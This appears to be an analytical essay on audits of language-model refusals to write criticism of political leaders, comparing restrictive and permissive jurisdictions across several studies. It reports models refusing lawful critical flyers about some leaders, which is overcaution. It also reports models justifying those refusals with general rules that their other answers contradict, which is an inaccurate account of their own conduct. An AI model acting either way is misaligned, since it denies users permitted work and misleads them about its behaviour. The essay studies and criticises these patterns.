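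The Board counted evasive answers as refusals, such as a flyer that praised its target or a limerick that contained no criticism. Experts labeled 1,090 responses by hand, and the Board used these to build seven automatic classifiers, one for each type of request. Two people then independently labeled each of 390 further responses and almost always agreed. The classifiers matched the final human labels for 380 of the 390. Five of the ten mistakes were missed refusals and five were answers wrongly marked as refusals, so the mistakes shouldn't have changed the overall refusal rate.

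### Which requests the models refused

| Request | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flyers and limericks | 14% | 34% |
| Opinions | 41% | 41% |
| Violent content | 94% | 92% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. The Board estimates an odds ratio of 8.63 for it. The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of other answers, so this doesn't mean that refusals were 8.63 times as common. Refusal rates of 14% and 34% give odds of 0.16 and 0.52, a ratio of about three. The Board's ratio is larger because it estimates the difference for a given model, whereas the overall percentages mix models that never refused with models that refused often. Its 95% interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.10, partly because there were only ten jurisdictions.

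The next table gives the refusal rates for critical flyers and limericks that the Board reports in its text for individual models.

| Model | Permissive | Restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

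GPT-5.2 refused fairly often but almost equally for both groups. Grok 4 Fast never refused to criticize anyone, but it was the only model with a meaningful gap on violent content, refusing 89% of those requests for restrictive jurisdictions and 61% for permissive ones. The Board's text doesn't include separate figures for restrictive and permissive jurisdictions for Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5 mini. Their rates for restrictive jurisdictions must average about 66% for the average across all ten models to be 34%.

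Taiwan doesn't fit the overall pattern, because it is a permissive jurisdiction but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive jurisdictions. The Board's table comparing Taiwan with the other four permissive jurisdictions conflicts with the Board's text for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models. In the table, for example, Gemini 3 Pro refused 7.5% of requests about Taiwan and 3.2% of those about the other four. That is about 4% for all five, but the figure in the text is 1%.

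The most likely cause is mislabeled rows. Every row would match the text if the numbers were in alphabetical order by model but the names beside them were not. The figures for both Claude models, Grok 4 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick are in the right place either way. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan and 47.5% for the other four, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5%. The averages over all ten models, which don't depend on the labels, are 23.5% for Taiwan and 11.1% for the other four.

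### Three models and ten leaders

The Board gives the most detail about flyers against named leaders. The table shows how many of the five requested flyers each model produced.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | Not reported | 0 | 0 |
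| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick distinguished more sharply than Claude Sonnet 4 between leaders of permissive and restrictive jurisdictions. They never refused a flyer against a leader of a permissive jurisdiction, whereas Claude refused seven out of 25. But they wrote every flyer against Erdogan, although Turkey is one of the restrictive jurisdictions. The two models differed most over bin Salman, whom Llama criticized four times and Gemini once.

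Charles and Sihamoni are the best natural pair to compare because both are constitutional monarchs who reign without governing. Gemini and Llama wrote all ten flyers against Charles and none of the ten against Sihamoni. A rule based on power can't explain this difference, and neither can a rule that gives famous people less protection, unless it counts Sihamoni, a reigning king, as not famous enough to criticize.

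### How much five answers can show

Five refusals in five attempts leave the true refusal rate quite uncertain. A model that refuses 48% of the time would refuse five times in a row with a probability of 0.48⁵, or about 2.5%, so the 95% interval for five out of five runs from about 48% to 100%. For a model that never refused in five attempts, the interval runs from 0% to about 52%.

Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five flyers against Xi and none of the five against Trump, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. If the model had been equally likely to refuse a flyer against either man, its five refusals could have fallen among the ten answers in 252 equally likely ways, only two of which put all the refusals with one leader. The probability of such a complete split (the *p*-value) is therefore 2/252, or about 0.008.

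Smaller differences are much weaker evidence. Claude refused two of the five flyers against Ishiba and none against Trump, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.44). Nine leaders also make 36 possible pairs, so a reader who picks out the most striking one will sometimes be picking a chance result.

A better comparison is between the two groups the Board had chosen in advance. Claude refused 19 of the 20 flyers against the four leaders of restrictive jurisdictions for whom the Board gives counts. Of the 126 ways to choose four leaders from the nine, only two produce as many as 19 refusals, so a result this extreme would occur about 1.6% of the time if the grouping had nothing to do with Claude's answers. The same calculation gives 2.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and for Llama 4 Maverick, each with ten leaders.

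Those results support the Board's finding, but they aren't three independent confirmations because they all involve the same leaders. Researchers need to test more leaders, rather than repeat the test on the same ones, to learn whether the pattern extends to other countries.

### Rules that the models cited but didn't apply

When the models refused, they often claimed to be following a general rule. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Erdogan and added, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country," but it wrote all five flyers against Trump. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer against Xi, saying it didn't produce content attacking "specific world leaders and public figures", but it wrote all 25 flyers against the leaders of permissive jurisdictions. Eight of the ten models cited a rule against targeting particular leaders at least once but wrote such material at other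 times. The other two, Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, never refused a flyer.

Gemini's refusal cited Xi's status as a public figure as a reason to protect him, although that status is normally a reason to allow criticism. A user who saw only that answer might conclude that Google had a strict but neutral rule, and would have to ask for a flyer against someone else to find out otherwise.

The flyers against Trump show that the cited rule doesn't describe what the model does, but they don't show why it refused in Xi's case. A model produces its explanation the same way as the rest of its answer, by generating text that fits, and refusals very often cite a general policy. The model also wrote each answer in a separate conversation, so it had no record of the Trump flyers when it wrote that it treats all leaders alike. The Board itself warns that these explanations are unreliable.

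Anthropic's published 2025 system prompt for the Claude apps discouraged creative writing about real public figures, a rule somewhat like the one Claude cited. But the Board's requests carried a different system prompt, which told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. Some trace of the rule could have remained from training, but that explanation would also need to account for why criticism of Charles was acceptable and criticism of Vajiralongkorn was not.

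### Local law and the safety of protesters

One possible cause is that the models have absorbed the speech laws of the countries concerned. Gemini 3 Pro told a user that it couldn't write material that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which make it a crime to insult a monarch. But such a law covers a rude limerick as well as a flyer, and nearly all the models that refused anything refused flyers more often than limericks. These laws would also make it risky to call a ruler bad at his job, but the refusal rate for opinions was the same in both groups. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick answered the question about supporting authorities in restrictive jurisdictions, it told the user not to support them. Turkey and Taiwan are also exceptions, so copied laws can explain only part of the pattern.

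Concern for protesters explains more of it. The flyer request began "There is a protest in", followed by the name of the jurisdiction. Somebody would presumably hand out a flyer against the Thai king in Thailand, and might go to prison for it. The limerick request placed nobody in Thailand, which would explain why the models refused it less often. The models' rationales also support this explanation. When the models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their rationales mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments. But those rationales are no more reliable than the cited rules, and a protest in Taipei isn't especially dangerous.

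The wording of the requests also weakens the Board's main conclusion, which is that the models carry restrictive laws into free countries. The Board gives the example of protesters in Brisbane who want material about events in China or Saudi Arabia. It sent its requests from Australia, but their text did not mention Australia, and the flyer was always for a protest in the target's own country. A protester in Brisbane would presumably say the protest was in Brisbane.

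Researchers could separate these causes by changing the leader and the place independently. The table shows what a model would do if only one cause applied.

| Flyer requested | Obeying laws against insulting local rulers | Protecting protesters | Shielding the leader everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Xi, for a protest in Beijing | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Against Xi, for a protest in Brisbane | Write | Write | Refuse |
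| Against Australia's prime minister, for a protest in Beijing | Write | Refuse | Write |

The Board tested only the kind of request in the first row, where all three motives lead to a refusal. The Board's concern about free countries would have much better support if the models also refused the flyer for Brisbane.

Refusing is a poor way to protect anyone, even if the motive is safety. A person planning a protest in Bangkok almost certainly knows more about the danger than the model does, and can still write a flyer without it. The model could supply the text along with a warning about the law. That would also help someone who lives abroad and faces little risk.

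### Newer evidence from paired requests

No published study appears to have repeated the Board's requests on newer models. In the closest one, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote 72 political requests in which a citizen wants help with something lawful and peaceful. Each request had three versions that were identical except for the cities and the name of the government, so the same petition could concern China, a foreign democracy or an invented country.

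Four American models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused 22.9% of the requests about China, none about the foreign democracy and 0.3% about the invented country. Four Chinese models refused 86.1%, 24.0% and 28.5%, respectively. Changing the country therefore changed the refusal rates of both groups, and the results for the invented country show that an unfamiliar place name wasn't enough to cause refusals.

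Half of the requests involved organizing other people, and the rest only expressed a view. Across all three settings, the American models refused 15.0% of the organizing requests and 0.5% of the others. Nearly all of their refusals concerned China, which implies that they refused at least 44% of the requests to organize something there. The regression results imply that they refused about two thirds of those requests when the activity opposed the Chinese government and about a quarter when it supported the government.

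That resembles the gap between flyers and limericks, and it fits a concern for safety, since organizing against the Chinese government is more dangerous than organizing for it. It also partly fits earlier research, cited by Liu and colleagues, which found that China's censors suppress calls for collective action more than criticism. The study can't separate these explanations, because a citizen who wants to organize a petition in Shanghai appears to be in Shanghai. It also names cities and governments but not leaders, so it shows that a country can trigger refusals, but not whether a leader's name has any effect of its own.

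*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tested models on controversial and censored political content and concluded that the country in question made no difference to the pattern of refusals. This may conflict less than it seems to with the country effect the Board found. The Board also found no significant difference for opinions or violent content, so the effect may depend on what the user asks the model to produce.

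### Training data and deliberate policy

A model may be more likely to criticize leaders who are often criticized in its training data, but this doesn't seem to fully explain the refusals. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) argues that journalists in free countries publish a lot of criticism of their own governments, while authoritarian states suppress it. English-language training data probably contains thousands of attacks on Trump and very few on Sihamoni. But a model trained on little text about Sihamoni would be more likely to write a vague flyer than to refuse. English criticism of Xi is also abundant, yet Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against him.

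State propaganda in the training data might also have an effect. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found evidence that government control of the media influences what models write. They asked several commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 69% to 88% of the time, depending on the model.

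Those results are about favourable answers rather than refusals, and the Board used only English. Llama 4 Maverick advised users not to support the Chinese authorities, usually citing human rights, but still refused to write a flyer against Xi, so a favourable view of him is very unlikely to explain the refusal. Training data could have contributed in another way, by teaching the model that criticizing certain rulers leads to arrest, which would explain its caution about safety or law.

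There is only weak evidence for another possible explanation, that developers decided to protect particular leaders. Gemini 3 Pro refused most requests for flyers against four rulers, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none against anyone. Google would have had little reason to shield the king of Thailand in only one of the two models. A deliberate policy is more plausible for DeepSeek, since Chinese rules require the company to restrict political content. Both DeepSeek models answered every time that there were no good reasons to protest against the Chinese authorities.

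Deliberate policy is a better explanation for refusals to give opinions, which varied a lot between models but not between the two groups of jurisdictions. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic has trained Claude for "even-handedness" since early 2024. Its models tended to offer several perspectives instead of a yes or no. This policy doesn't explain the flyers, though, because if applied properly, it would have made Claude treat Xi and Trump alike.

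The Board says it can't determine the cause. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Board member Suzor suggests that developers' failure to check for such effects could explain many of them without any deliberate censorship. For the American models, I find learned caution about certain countries a more convincing explanation than a list of protected leaders, because the refusals depend so much on what the user asks for. The developers could help settle the question, but they haven't commented publicly. Meta declined to comment to Osmonbekov, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI didn't respond. Tang received no immediate replies from the companies she contacted.

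### Names and offices

The Board included both names and offices so that differences in fame between leaders would matter less, but it didn't compare refusal rates for the two, which is the most useful missing comparison for someone studying status rules. If a model refused every flyer against "King Vajiralongkorn" but wrote every flyer against "the King of Thailand", it would seem to be applying a rule about named individuals, since both requests attack the same man. If it refused both equally often, the cause would more likely be the office or the country. The Board collected the responses needed to check this when it asked every model for five flyers and five limericks about each name and each office.

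The study also included no private individuals, activists or minor officials. All ten named targets were current or very recent national leaders, so none was a borderline case. The results show that a model can treat clear public figures inconsistently, but not how it would treat the flood campaigner.

### An earlier test on British politicians

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) compared politicians within one country, which removes differences between national laws. They built a set of test prompts called DisElect and used part of it to ask 13 models to write news articles, tweets and replies about 50 members of the UK Parliament. The list had 20 Labour members, 20 Conservatives and 10 from other parties, with equal numbers of women and men in each group.

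Each politician appeared in 20 prompts, which made four claims about them. Three were accusations: misusing campaign funds, colluding with China and possessing drugs. The fourth was that the politician had approved a nuclear power station in their constituency, which some voters would welcome. Refusing these prompts mostly protected the politicians, while refusing to write a flyer against a head of state mainly limits the user.

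Most of the models rarely refused. The researchers looked for patterns in the three that refused often: Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all long superseded. All three refused more often for women than for men, and more often for Labour members than for Conservatives or members of other parties. On average, they refused most often for Labour women and least often for Conservative men. The order of the groups was similar across the three models, with a median rank correlation of 0.90, although a high correlation is easier to get with only six groups.

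The researchers balanced the list by party and gender but not by fame or office. If the Labour women were better known or had been abused online more often, the models might have responded to that. Ten women are also too few to represent all the women in a party precisely.

The party gap might also come from the imagined speaker. Many of the prompts asked for a tweet by a left-wing or right-wing citizen, and all three models refused the right-wing version much more often. Every politician was paired equally often with both kinds of speaker, so an uneven mix of speakers can't explain the gap. But the models may have refused right-wing attacks on Labour politicians especially often. Suppose a model refuses half of those and 10% of everything else. With equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing tweets, it would refuse 30% of the tweets about Labour members and 10% of those about Conservatives,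 even though it refuses left-wing attacks on both parties at the same rate. Williams and colleagues report refusals by speaker and by party separately, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened. An audit of named politicians should report refusals for every combination of speaker and party.
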